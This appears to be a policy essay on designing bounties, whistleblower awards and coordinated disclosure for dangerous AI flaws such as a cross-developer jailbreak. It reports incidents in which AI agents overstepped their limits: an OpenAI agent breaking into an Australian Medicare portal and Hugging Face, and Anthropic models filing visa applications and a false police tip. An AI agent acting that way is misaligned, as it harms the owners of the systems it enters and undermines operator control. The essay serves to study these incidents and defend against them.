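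Three multipliers can increase the base reward. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* gives 1.15 for a high-quality report and 1.30 for a flaw in a recently launched feature. A loyalty scheme with five levels adds more for people who have taken part for longer. OpenAI's example for a researcher at the top level comes to $171,925, which implies a loyalty multiplier of 1.15:

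$100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 = $171,925.

Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* points out that the $172,000 reward is an illustration, not a sum OpenAI has paid. Another of the company's examples is a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click. Its reward would rise from $6,500 to $51,577, which is the $30,000 base with the same three multipliers applied. Short campaigns for new features will also have their own bonus pools.

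Even the new maximum is a poor guide to a typical award. Punto Informatico reports that researchers at Parameter Labs received $5,000 for a vulnerability that exposed private chats, although it gives a flaw that exposed users' messages as an example of the exceptional kind that can earn up to $100,000. A review body could publish the average award in each tier next to the maximum.

The bonus for new features would suit a body that tests AI models, because outsiders have had the least time to find a model's flaws in its first weeks. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* also recommends higher bounties when severe flaws are more likely to remain. The loyalty bonus is less suitable for people who report only once, or who use a new pseudonym each time to avoid building a recognisable record.

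OpenAI's rule on back payment is worth copying. When the company announces new rates, they apply to reports still awaiting an award. For awards made in the previous 30 days, it pays the difference if the new rates would have been higher, including any loyalty bonus. A researcher who suspects that an increase is coming therefore has less reason to delay a report, at least in the month before the increase. A review body that expects to raise its rates once a year could extend the period to a full year, which would cost more but remove most of the reward for waiting.

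### Where the money could come from

Developers would benefit if a review body found flaws in their models, but each would prefer the others to pay for it. A levy solves this by charging all of them under the same rule. A levy of 0.01 per cent would raise $1 million a year for every $10 billion of annual revenue. A voluntary levy could start sooner than a compulsory one, but any company that disliked a finding could leave. Members could reduce this risk by committing several years' money in advance. Developers should not set the size of bounties, because every award draws attention to a failure and they might press for low ones.

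Philanthropists could move faster and might accept the risk that nobody claims the prize. They could also pay for findings that no developer wants to hear. However, a donor's interests may change after a few years, and some wealthy donors hold shares in AI companies. A government can afford larger sums and has a duty to protect people who aren't customers of any developer. But annual budgets make long-term commitments difficult, and reporters may fear that an intelligence agency would rather use a flaw than fix it. Having several funders would make the body less dependent on any one of them, provided none can demand the details of a finding in return.

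Reporters also have to believe that the money will still be there after the body has read their report. The body could place it in escrow with a bank or law firm, which would release it when a named assessor certifies that a finding qualifies. The bank or law firm would need to see only the certificate. The escrow agreement should also say what happens if the body closes and when the funders can take back unclaimed money, because otherwise the funders might never agree to lock it away.

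The body should also promise not to cut bounties retroactively. It could use the receipts described earlier to guarantee each reporter at least the bounty that applied on the date of their fingerprint. A researcher halfway through a search could still see the bounty cut before they find anything, so the body should announce reductions several months in advance.

Full escrow becomes expensive when the prize is large and a claim is unlikely. Insurance could be cheaper, and golf tournaments already use it to cover prizes for a hole in one. If a prize of $10 million had a 2 per cent chance of being claimed each year, an insurer would charge $200,000 a year plus a margin. Insurers can price the golf policies because they know roughly how often golfers hit a hole in one, but nobody knows how often researchers will find a catastrophic flaw. The insurer would also have a financial interest in rejecting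 claims, so it should have no part in judging them.

### Making offenders pay

If a finding exposes wrongdoing, the wrongdoer could fund the bounty. The economist Robin Hanson proposed fine-insured bounties, a general system in which anyone can hunt for offenders and compulsory insurance guarantees that the fines get paid. Extinction Bounties, a website of theoretical policies, describes a version limited to activities that threaten human survival. Lawmakers would attach huge fines to listed activities, such as training a new frontier AI model or trying to engineer a dangerous virus. Anyone in the world could submit evidence, and if it led to a conviction, they would receive a bounty from the offender's fine.

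In the scheme, insurance pays the fine when the offender can't, and it gives the insurer a reason to watch its clients. A company that behaved suspiciously would face higher premiums or lose its cover, as a reckless driver does. Extinction Bounties argues that Hanson's system would be too powerful for everyday offences, where discretion and the occasional warning are useful, but that existential risks justify it.

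This could finance rewards that no charity could afford. If a court fined a developer $500 million and the law gave the hunter 20 per cent, the award would be $100 million and the review body would pay nothing. But the website's claim that insurance would stop even states from escaping is too optimistic. A state can refuse to buy the insurance, and a private insurer may be unable to cover a fine large enough to deter a very rich company.

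The scheme also works only if someone has committed an offence. It can't pay for the shared jailbreak unless weak safeguards are illegal, and a hazard without a fix may be nobody's fault. The employee's report fits much better, as long as the law forbids developers from hiding dangerous test results. Even then, a conviction might take years, while the employee could lose their salary within days of coming forward.

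Paying the employee a share of the fine may also encourage them to wait. If the fine grows with the seriousness of the offence, someone who learns of a hidden result before a model's release could earn more by reporting it afterwards. The law could counter this by paying a larger share for earlier reports, and the largest for evidence that arrives while the developer can still postpone the release.

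## Deciding who is paid, and when

After a review body has set a bounty and set aside the money, it still needs rules on who is eligible, how to divide an award among several people, when to pay it and how to correct mistakes. Some of the most detailed rules come from American whistleblower programmes.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, pays people who volunteer original information that leads to penalties of more than $1 million. They receive between 10 and 30 per cent of what the government collects. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the agency awarded a total of more than $60 million to 48 people that year. It received about 27,000 tips, roughly 12,000 of them from two people.

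In October 2026 the US Justice Department began a very different scheme, the Fraud Whistleblower Incentive Program (WHIP). It pays $10,000 to $30,000 for a tip about health-care fraud or fraud against certain federal programmes, after prosecutors bring charges.

### Who is eligible

The people who caused a danger often know the most about it. The SEC will pay someone who took part in a fraud, but not someone convicted of a related crime. When deciding awards, it also excludes penalties based mainly on conduct the whistleblower directed, planned or initiated. It can reduce a participant's award further, and did so four times in fiscal 2025.

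WHIP is stricter. A&O Shearman's *DOJ Launches Fraud Whistleblower Incentive Program Offering Up-Front Rewards At Charging Stage* (2026) explains that anyone who "meaningfully participated" in the crime is ineligible, unless they were plainly among the least culpable. In its 2024 programme on corporate crime, the Justice Department considers offering culpable reporters a non-prosecution agreement instead of money, an option a private review body doesn't have.

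A review body should refuse to pay anyone who planted a flaw to report it, because the bounty would then reward people for creating flaws. An engineer who weakened a safeguard by mistake should remain eligible. Someone who helped hide a test result on a manager's orders is a harder case. A reduced award seems better than a ban, since everyone who knows about the result may have helped hide it.

A developer's own safety testers already earn a salary for finding flaws. If they could also collect a $200,000 bounty, some might save their best discoveries for the review body. The SEC has the same problem with compliance and audit staff, who generally can't claim awards for what they learn at work. It makes an exception if they reasonably believe a report is necessary to prevent substantial financial injury, or that the company is obstructing an investigation. They can also claim 120 days after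 raising the matter internally, and WHIP uses the same period.

That is too long for AI. In SecureBio's tests described earlier, the evaluators received early versions of the model only 22 days before its public release. A review body could let safety staff claim an award after 14 days, or immediately if the model will be released sooner or the developer is concealing evidence. The wait should apply only to the award, and the body should accept the report at any time.

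Economic sanctions may make it illegal to pay certain people, or anyone in certain countries. In 2022, Nick Beckstead announced a prize for work on AI from the Future Fund, a philanthropic organisation. The rules made winners responsible for checking that they could legally accept the money. A review body has to check too, because it may also break the law by paying. If its lawyers agree, it could accept the report and set the award aside until the government permits the payment. Reporters should know before they hand anything over that sanctions may delay or prevent payment.

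A review body can't check whether someone is on a sanctions list without knowing their name. The SEC accepts anonymous tips through a lawyer, who must verify the tipster's identity, but the tipster has to identify themselves to the SEC before it pays. The review body could instead use a separate payment agent, such as a law firm. The agent would check the name, handle the tax and send the money without learning what the finding was, and the body would never learn the name. Anyone unwilling to trust the agent with their name would have to give up the award.

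### Dividing an award between several people

Suppose that A has a method that would earn $20,000 by itself. B has an extension that earns nothing alone but makes A's method work on more models, and the two together merit $50,000. If A reports first, four possible rules give these results:

| Rule | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| First to report | $20,000 | Nothing |
| Equal shares | $25,000 | $25,000 |
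| What each report adds when it arrives | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| Shapley value | $35,000 | $15,000 |

The Shapley value, from game theory, is the average value a person adds across all possible orders of arrival. If A arrives first, A adds $20,000 and B adds $30,000. If B arrives first, B adds nothing and A adds $50,000. A's average is therefore $35,000 and B's is $15,000.

Paying only the first reporter is simple and encourages speed. But B then has no reason to send in the extension, and the developers may repair only the weaker attack. If the full $50,000 goes to whoever first submits the complete method, A would want to keep quiet while looking for the extension, and B would want to copy A's notes and submit both parts. A dated fingerprint protects A only if A deposited it before B saw the notes.

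Equal shares avoid arguments about who did what. The Future Fund's prize used them for coauthors who had not stated another split. However, equal shares reward people for adding names. If A brings in a friend who did nothing, the pair take two of the three shares, or about $33,300 instead of $25,000. A also has little reason to work with B, because A gets only $5,000 of the $30,000 that their collaboration adds to the value of the finding.

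Paying for what each report adds on arrival encourages both people to wait while the flaw stays open, even though this method seems fairer. A would earn $50,000 instead of $20,000 by reporting second, and B would earn $30,000 instead of nothing.

The Shapley value removes this problem because the order no longer matters. The body can pay A $20,000 immediately, then another $15,000 to A and $15,000 to B when the extension arrives. But false names can still distort the result. If A splits the method into two halves that are useless separately and files them under two names, each half earns $20,000, so A gains $5,000 and B's share falls to $10,000. B can gain more by filing a copy of A's method under a false name. Averaging over the six possible orders gives A $15,000, the copy $15,000 and the extension $20,000, so B collects $35,000 instead of $15,000.

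Timestamped receipts can prevent most copying if the body gives no credit for anything an earlier receipt covers. The payment agent could also notice when one person is using two names, but not when that person has an accomplice.

The Shapley value also requires a price for every combination of reports. There are 3 combinations for two reporters, 7 for three and 1,023 for ten, and the panel would have to guess many of the prices. The body would have to keep reports that earn nothing, or it might never notice that B's extension completes A's method.

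The SEC divides an award among claimants without a formula, considering how significant each person's information was, when it arrived and how much they helped. The total can't exceed 30 per cent of the money collected, however many people share it. Mondaq's *DOJ Antitrust Division Offers New Incentives For Reporting Antitrust Violations* describes the same ceiling in a programme for reports of price-fixing and similar crimes. Extra claimants can't push the total above the ceiling, but they can reduce everyone else's share.

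A review body could ask collaborators to agree in writing on how to split a reward before they file. When reports are duplicates, it could pay whoever has the earliest receipt. It would then need the Shapley calculation only for strangers whose reports turn out to fit together, which should be rare enough for a panel to manage.

### When to pay

The body could pay when its assessors validate a finding, when the developer fixes the problem, or when a court or regulator reaches a final decision.

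By the time a finding is validated, the reporter has done most of the work and can't control what happens next. Paying then is quick, but the reporter may lose interest in helping with the repair. Waiting for a fix keeps them involved, but it also lets a developer delay the award by doing nothing, which may tempt the reporter to publish. For the shared jailbreak, payment would have to wait for the slowest of the three companies. If a hazard has no fix, the reporter might never be paid.

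The SEC pays a whistleblower only after it has collected the penalty and all appeals over the award have finished. In fiscal 2025, one whistleblower who had helped staff understand complicated transactions and identify key witnesses received no payment because the agency had collected nothing by the time of the final order.

Waiting also makes an award worth less. Suppose an employee could receive $100,000 in five years if a case succeeds, and the chance of success is 50 per cent. At a discount rate of 8 per cent a year, the offer is worth about $34,000 today (50,000 ÷ 1.08⁵). WHIP's top payment of $30,000 at the charging stage is nearly as attractive, and recipients remain eligible for larger awards from other programmes later.

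Benesch's *Cash At Indictment* (2026) argues that indictment is the wrong time to pay a tipster, because a grand jury has heard only the government's side. The tipster keeps the money even if the defendant is acquitted. Defence lawyers can also tell the trial jury that a witness has already profited from the charges. Benesch is a law firm that advises companies that might face such charges, but both points are reasonable. They apply more to an accusation that depends on one person's word than to a jailbreak, which an evaluator can reproduce before anyone is paid.

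For technical findings, a review body could pay 80 per cent on validation and the rest when the developer confirms a fix or after 90 days, whichever comes first. The reporter would have some reason to keep helping, and the developer could not delay the final payment indefinitely.

Whatever date the body chooses, it has to keep to its published terms. WHIP's launch shows how easily such terms can become unclear. CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will compensate fraud whistleblowers* reports that President Trump said tipsters would receive 1 per cent of the fraud they reported, or $1 billion in his example of a $100 billion fraud, with no limit and no need for criminal charges. The programme's website offered up to $30,000, and only if charges followed. Trump also said that he would decide who deserved a reward, and that two people competing for one might split it. Cyprus Mail's *Trump launches cash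 rewards for government fraud whistleblowers* (2026) reports that the Justice Department claimed "sole discretion" for itself.

The programme's first $10,000 went to Nick Shirley, a YouTuber, for a video about childcare centres in Minnesota. CBS News' *Trump presents $10,000 check to Nick Shirley* dates the video to December 2025, ten months before the programme existed. Nobody immediately explained how officials had chosen him. A potential tipster would have struggled to work out how much they might earn or who would pay. To guard against this, the SEC's rules bar anyone from promising an award on the agency's behalf except as the rules provide. A review body should adopt the same rule for its directors and donors.

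### Correcting a mistake

The body will sometimes reject a real finding, credit the wrong person or pay for something false. The SEC gives claimants several chances to object. Its Claims Review Staff send each claimant a preliminary decision with reasons. The claimant can ask to see the material behind it and has 60 days to respond. The staff then reconsider, after which any commissioner can call for a full review. The SEC uses a shorter process for claims that plainly fail. It can also ban people who make three or more frivolous claims, and it banned five in fiscal 2025.

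People can appeal to a court over whether the SEC should give them an award, but not over its size or how the SEC divided it, as long as the total is between 10 and 30 per cent. WHIP allows no appeal. That may be tolerable for a $10,000 award, but it's a poor rule for one that someone has spent a year earning.

The Future Fund's 2022 contest offered $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that changed or otherwise informed the fund's views about the future of AI. Beckstead recognised that entrants might not trust people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on those views to admit they were wrong. The fund therefore arranged for a second panel of superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, to review some of the most popular and nominated entries. A company called Good Judgment would choose the panel, which would judge independently.

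The panel could add winners but not remove any. If it thought the judges had overlooked an entry that deserved one of the largest prizes, worth $500,000 to $1.5 million, the fund would pay the entrant at least $200,000. It would make at most one such award in each of three categories. This would have corrected only part of the mistake, but it gave entrants some protection while limiting how much the panel could spend. The fund would not explain individual rejections or hear appeals, so an entrant whom both the judges and the panel overlooked had no recourse.

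The panel had no money of its own. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose foundation backed the fund, filed for bankruptcy, and the fund's staff resigned. In a personal note at the top of the announcement, Beckstead called it "very unlikely" that anyone would receive the prizes. Independent judges are little use if their awards can be paid only while the original funder survives. The SEC pays awards from a separate Investor Protection Fund, which is financed by penalties and held about $318 million at the end of fiscal 2025. A review body's appeal panel should likewise have a reserve in escrow.

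Appeals can expose a dangerous finding to more people, because each new judge might need to read it. A panel can settle many disputes without reading the finding, using receipts to decide who filed first and employment history to decide who is eligible. Only an appeal about whether the finding is real or how serious it is needs another specialist. If the body pays for a finding that later proves false, it should recover the money only from reporters who lied, so that honest reporters can safely spend their awards.

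### When a payment reveals the finding

Even a short award notice can reveal a secret. Under the test-based tiers suggested earlier, a $300,000 award would show attackers that one method works on three companies' models. The winner's specialism could reveal more, a risk acknowledged in the forum proposal.

Delaying the payment would help, but the reporter may need the money. The body can usually pay promptly and delay only the announcement until every affected developer has fixed the problem. WHIP doesn't pay until prosecutors unseal the charges, which also keeps the payment from alerting a defendant.

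The body could also publish only a yearly total of its awards. A total hides little in a year with one large award and three small ones, so the body may have to combine several years or give a broad range. If a hazard has no fix, the safest course is to publish nothing about the individual award.

The SEC sometimes leaves the amount out of its award orders. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Whistleblower Program Sees Dramatic Drop in 2025 Award Payouts* counts six such orders from fiscal 2025. The SEC also generally invites claims after every case with penalties above $1 million, so an invitation doesn't reveal whether there was a whistleblower. A review body could similarly announce repairs in the same words whether a reporter or the developer's own staff found the flaw.

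Secret payments make it easier for staff to reward their friends. An outside auditor should therefore see every payment, its receipt and the panel's certificate, and check that the amount matches the published tier, but doesn't need to see the method. The payment agent could confirm that the recipient is not related to anyone on the staff. The SEC also excludes relatives of its staff. The GAO, the US government's audit office, audits the SEC's award fund each year and found its 2025 accounts fairly presented. But an audit of the accounts can't establish whether the right people received awards, so the review body's auditor should also examine a sample of rejected claims.

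### Paying the employee

The employee with evidence of a hidden test result would be eligible under these rules, even if finding such results was their job, because the developer is concealing the result. If the employee helped hide it, the body could reduce the award. If a colleague later supplies the missing test records, the body should decide how to divide the award between them, without telling either person who the other is.

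Rewarding the employee is harder than rewarding whoever reports the jailbreak, because the case may depend on the employee's word and the developer's lawyers would certainly mention a prize to discredit them. But an employee who has lost their salary can't wait years for a verdict. The body could cover legal fees and lost wages from the start, at a fixed rate, whether or not anyone believes the accusation. It could then pay a modest award once an independent panel has confirmed the evidence, without waiting for a court. The developer might still try to discredit the employee, but compensation for a loss is easier to defend than a reward for accusing someone.

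The employee may also qualify for a much larger public award. If the developer misled investors about the test, the SEC might bring a case, and an award of 10 per cent of a $50 million penalty would be $5 million. An employee who first reports internally, or to certain public authorities, keeps the date of that report if they file with the SEC within 120 days. A private review body is not among the listed recipients, so an employee who waits for its verdict could lose their priority. The body should explain this at the first contact, so that the employee's lawyer can file in time. WHIP is unlikely to help, because it covers only health care and certain federal programmes.

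The body should not announce the award separately, even without naming the recipient. If one of the few people who saw the result has just resigned, the date of the payment might be enough to identify them.

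## Passing a finding to those who can act

A review body can confirm a finding and pay for it without making anyone safer. The danger falls only when somebody repairs the model, stops the release or prepares a defence. Gregory Lewis's principle, that disclosure should favour good actors over bad ones as far as possible, usually leads to something between telling everyone and telling no one. The body can work out where a particular finding belongs by asking four questions:

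- Who can reduce the risk?
- Who could misuse the finding?
- What is the least detail each recipient needs?
- What happens if a recipient does nothing?

### Choosing the recipients

People who aren't responsible for a risk can sometimes help reduce it. If a model gives someone dangerous biological advice, its developer can fix the safeguard, and a company that makes DNA to order can refuse to supply what the person needs. The body handling the finding should first list the actions that would help, then find someone with the power to take each one. Officials who can't act on the finding don't need to be told about it, even if they are senior.

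Each new recipient increases the chance of a leak. If each organisation has a 2 per cent chance of leaking during the embargo, telling three creates about a 6 per cent chance of at least one leak, and telling 30 raises it to 45 per cent. A recipient may also misuse a finding without leaking it. A rival could hint at the weakness to a customer, an intelligence agency could exploit it, and a developer accused of misconduct could use the report to work out who wrote it.

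Most recipients can act on much less than the full report. For the shared jailbreak, the body might divide the information like this:

| Recipient | What they can do | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards team at each of the three developers | Repair the model | The full method, without the dangerous answers |
| Chief executive of each developer | Assign more staff or withdraw the model | The severity, the deadline and the model versions at risk |
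| Regulator | Press for restrictions or order them | The evaluator's results and each developer's progress |
| Other developers | Find out whether their models have the same flaw | An offer of a test |
| Public | Judge the companies | Which safeguards failed and whether they now work |

Before sending a notice, the body should decide what it will do if the recipient doesn't respond, and include that plan in the notice. It can go to someone more senior, then to a regulator or a company that hosts the model, and finally to the public. It rarely has to reveal the method behind the finding, because a regulator can put pressure on a developer knowing only that a safeguard failed an independent test.

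### Coordinated disclosure with several developers

When several companies share a flaw, the body should notify them all at the same time. If it told one first, that company's repair might show attackers what to try on the others.

Embargoes that involve many companies are fragile. In June 2017 Google told Intel and other chip makers about the flaws later named Spectre and Meltdown, which affected most of the world's computers. The companies planned to announce them on 9 January 2018, but the repairs required unusual changes to the public code of the Linux operating system. Outsiders noticed the changes and guessed the reason, and the news came out six days early. Developers of closed AI models can hide repairs more easily because outsiders can't read their code, but attentive users may still notice when a model starts refusing requests it used to answer.

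The body also has to choose a deadline. The coordination centre CERT/CC normally publishes software flaws 45 days after it first contacts the vendor, and Google's Project Zero team allows 90 days. These periods reflect how long vendors need to write a patch and how long users take to install it. A company that runs its model on its own computers can change it for everyone at once, so 30 days seems a reasonable starting point for a jailbreak.

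A longer embargo gives attackers more time to find the flaw themselves. If they have a 1 per cent chance each day, their chance of finding it is 26 per cent over 30 days and 60 per cent over 90. But a very short deadline encourages narrow repairs that block little more than one wording of an attack. The body could allow one 14-day extension if the developer has a repair in testing and restricts the dangerous subject in the meantime.

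None of this works for open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers. The developer can fix the vulnerability in the next version but can't recall the copies people already have. Those copies stay vulnerable, so publishing the jailbreak method may never become safe.

### A proposed coordination centre

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) argues for shared infrastructure to distribute flaw reports, partly because jailbreaks often transfer between providers' systems. A summary by Longpre and Appel, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, describes the proposed organisation, an AI Disclosure Coordination Center. The centre would receive standardised reports and pass them to everyone involved in the repair, including data suppliers, model developers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies. The public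 would find out later. For sensitive flaws, the centre would set the disclosure period and help settle requests to extend it.

This would spare the reporter from having to find and contact every company. Many products contain an undisclosed general-purpose model, so one researcher can't be expected to trace them all. With the FLARE-AI form, the reporter still has to choose the recipients, and nobody manages the embargo afterwards.

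A long distribution list is much less suitable for a catastrophic finding. An app maker usually can't repair the underlying model, so it could wait for the developer's repair without knowing the method. The centre would also be an obvious target, as Longpre and colleagues warn in their FLARE-AI study that a central store of unrepaired flaws could attract attackers. A review body could take on the centre's coordinating role but send each recipient only what the table above allows.

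### Exchanges that operate now

Some AI companies already share findings with each other privately. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes a voluntary agreement that all six signed in March 2025. The agreement covers information about vulnerabilities (including jailbreaks), threats such as attempts to break into a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Members may use what they receive only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety or security.

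According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members have exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks. The FLARE-AI study, however, found that competitors rarely seem to share reports. Both could be right, because the exchange is confidential and had started only a few months before the study's interviews. Outsiders cannot check how much members share, how quickly, or whether they withhold embarrassing reports. In May 2026 the Forum was still planning to bring in other companies and exploring how to share with governments.

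Governments have been slower. In March 2026, organisations were still asking NIST, the US standards agency, for a shared database of AI vulnerabilities like the one for software (Technology Policy Institute, *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026*, 2026). Two months later, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) presented NIST's work on responding to AI incidents. Its subtitle, "Sketching the Problem Space", suggests that this work was still at an early stage.

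In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live State Department website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the White House's new Super Intelligence Force then told developers to disclose incidents immediately. Soon afterwards, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary practices for incidents in which an AI agent escapes its operator's control. These practices include channels for reporting incidents and near misses to the three agencies.

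It isn't clear how binding the White House's demand is. The task force called reporting a national security duty, but UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, citing other outlets, says there was no mention of monitoring or penalties. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the task force is considering mandatory reporting. Its recommendations are due on 1 February 2027, 120 days after 4 October. AI Central's *Thinking Outside the Box* describes a House bill that would require the largest developers to report certain incidents, but Congress hasn't passed it.

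California and the European Union legally require developers to report serious incidents. Under California's SB 53, developers normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a test, and the incident exposed gaps in both systems. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the think tank GovAI, reports that Californian officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold. OpenAI notified the EU, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons among developers. GovAI recommends requiring reports of near misses as well.

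None of these channels would reliably carry the shared jailbreak:

| Channel | Status | Would it carry the shared jailbreak? |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum exchange | Voluntary, operating | Yes, if a member submits it and all three developers belong |
| Reports to NIST, the NSA and CISA | Voluntary, new | Probably not, because the guidance concerns agents that act without instruction |
| White House task force | Process still in design | Perhaps, since its remit includes jailbreaks |
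| California and the EU | Legal duties | Probably not before somebody uses it to cause harm |

An international exchange is further off. The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety* reports that on 28 October Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested a small trial. Countries would first agree on incident categories and what to share, then work out how to exchange it securely.

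### The shared jailbreak, day by day

Suppose that an evaluator has reproduced the jailbreak on all three models and that each developer has signed a safe harbour. The body could then use this timetable:

| Day | What the body does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Sends a named contact at each developer the same short notice at the same hour, with the severity, the model versions, the embargo terms and the 30-day deadline |
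| 1 | Sends the method through an encrypted channel to each developer that has replied, and telephones any that hasn't |
| 3 | Asks each developer for a temporary measure, such as refusing a wider range of biology questions |
| 7 | Has the evaluator test the first repairs, including against reworded versions of the method |
| 10 | Offers other developers a test of their models |
| 14 | Reports any developer without a credible plan to its chief executive and the regulator |
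| 30 | Publishes a short notice if all three repairs work, or considers the single extension |
| 90 | Pays the rest of the award, if it hasn't already, and considers a fuller technical account |

The evaluator can run the test on day 10, and the body can then send the method only to companies whose models fail. Those companies would join the embargo with their own deadline. If the body instead sent the method to ten more companies to try themselves, most of them might learn a dangerous technique that doesn't affect them.

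Now suppose that the first developer repairs its model on day 5. The second developer's repair fails the evaluator's test on day 7, and a better one passes on day 12. By day 30, the third developer has acknowledged the notice but done nothing else. The first developer would like to announce its repair, but that could alert attackers to the weakness in the third developer's model. The embargo should therefore cover announcements as well as technical details, but it shouldn't stop anyone from installing a repair.

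The harder decision is whether to expose the third developer. In software security, the threat of publication works because customers can protect themselves, for example by switching a product off. The potential victims of a biological attack can't protect themselves that way. Publishing on day 30 would therefore punish the developer but also put the public at risk, and the developer probably knows this.

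A better rule would make escalation automatic at the deadline but allow publication of an unrepaired flaw only if publishing would reduce the danger. The body would first ask the regulator to restrict the model, or the company that hosts it to limit access. Once the flaw was repaired, the body would publish how many days each developer took. This penalty would come late, but a developer could be fairly sure of it. If attackers were already using the jailbreak, secrecy would protect much less, and the body could name the model at once while still withholding the method.

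### When the developer is slow to tell anyone

A developer that discovers a problem itself has to decide when to tell the people it affects. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and messages tabled in parliament:

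| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident during a review of past agent activity |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff notice the email, almost 36 hours later |
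| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |

KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, dated the breach to 18 July, but it was a month earlier in the tabled documents. The government said the agent had accessed no personal information, so the breach was far from a catastrophe. Albanese still complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and had notified the government in an unacceptable way.

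Up to 54 days passed before OpenAI recorded the incident, and another 29 before it sent the email. OpenAI attributes the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts" in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Investigating was legitimate, but OpenAI could have sent a provisional warning in August and the details later. The Frontier Model Forum warns that deadlines which assume a finished investigation will produce unreliable reports. A review body should ask for a first notice within 72 hours of a credible sign of danger and let the developer correct that notice without penalty.

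A deadline like this can't shorten the time it takes to discover an incident. In another incident that Hoefer describes, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. Most of the delay came before the company knew about the tip, so only better monitoring would have helped.

The Australian government also lost time. Services Australia left the portal online for five days after the email arrived, and the AI Safety Institute heard nothing for nine days. This seems to be partly because the email described a security vulnerability and the agency's staff handled it as one, marking its impact as "low". That rating was fair for the vulnerability, but the AI Safety Institute and other developers needed to know the more unusual finding, that an AI agent had broken into a government system without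 anyone asking it to. The review body should separate findings like these and send each to the people who can act on it. It should also use named contacts, keep a telephone number for each and treat a notice as delivered only when a person replies.

On 18 September, Services Australia's security chief wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to publicise the breach without mutual consent. He understandably wanted time to prepare, but such an agreement would let either side keep the breach secret indefinitely. The recipient of a finding should be able to request a delay but not veto publication.

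OpenAI has since adopted a framework for disclosing its models' misbehaviour. The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026) notes that the company had acknowledged some earlier incidents only after other people reported them. OpenAI now aims to publish incidents that are ready for disclosure within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* adds that it will publish reports even before it has fully dealt with the behaviour. This is an improvement, but OpenAI still judges when an incident is ready, so a review body's deadline should run from the date of its own notice.

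When an employee accuses a developer of hiding a test result, the body should first notify a regulator that can demand the original results, because a developer that was told first could delete records or look for the source. The body should suggest that the regulator order the developer to preserve the records of every recent safety test, so that the order doesn't reveal which result the employee saw. Where no regulator can demand the results, the body could approach an independent member of the developer's board, though directors may be tempted to protect the company. The developer should still have a chance to answer before anything becomes public, because the employee may have misunderstood the test.

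### When a government would rather use the flaw

Many findings need to go to governments, but some agencies collect software flaws for spying, police work or military operations. In the United States, officials weigh these uses against public safety through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose current charter the White House published in November 2017.

An agency that finds a previously unknown flaw submits it to a secretariat at the NSA, which tells the other agencies. Any agency with an interest can argue for disclosure or secrecy. An Equities Review Board, with members from the intelligence agencies and departments such as Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security, tries to reach a consensus and votes if it can't. If the board decides to disclose the flaw, the government tells the vendor, normally within seven business days. If the board decides to keep the flaw secret, it reconsiders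 at least once a year.

The board uses four groups of criteria:

- Defence: how many people rely on the product, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw, how much damage it could cause, and whether the vendor can repair it.
- Intelligence, law enforcement and military use: how valuable the flaw is and whether the government could get the same result another way.
- Commerce: how the decision would affect relations with industry if it became known.
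- International partnerships: how it would affect relations with other countries.

Critics object that a president can change the process because it is a policy, not a law. The NSA runs the secretariat even though it has much to gain from keeping flaws secret. The charter also exempts flaws covered by agreements with foreign partners or private companies, which could let a seller keep a flaw out of the process by contract. The government's first published figures reported 39 disclosures in the 2023 fiscal year, including 10 flaws that it had considered in earlier years. They didn't include the number withheld, so outsiders can't tell what share of flaws the government disclosed.

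A government that keeps a software flaw secret for its own use also has to keep its tools from leaking. The best-known failure involved a flaw in Microsoft Windows that the NSA had used for years. Hackers obtained the agency's tool, EternalBlue, and published it in April 2017. The following month it helped the WannaCry attack spread to computers around the world, including those of British hospitals. Microsoft had issued a patch in March, but many organisations hadn't installed it.

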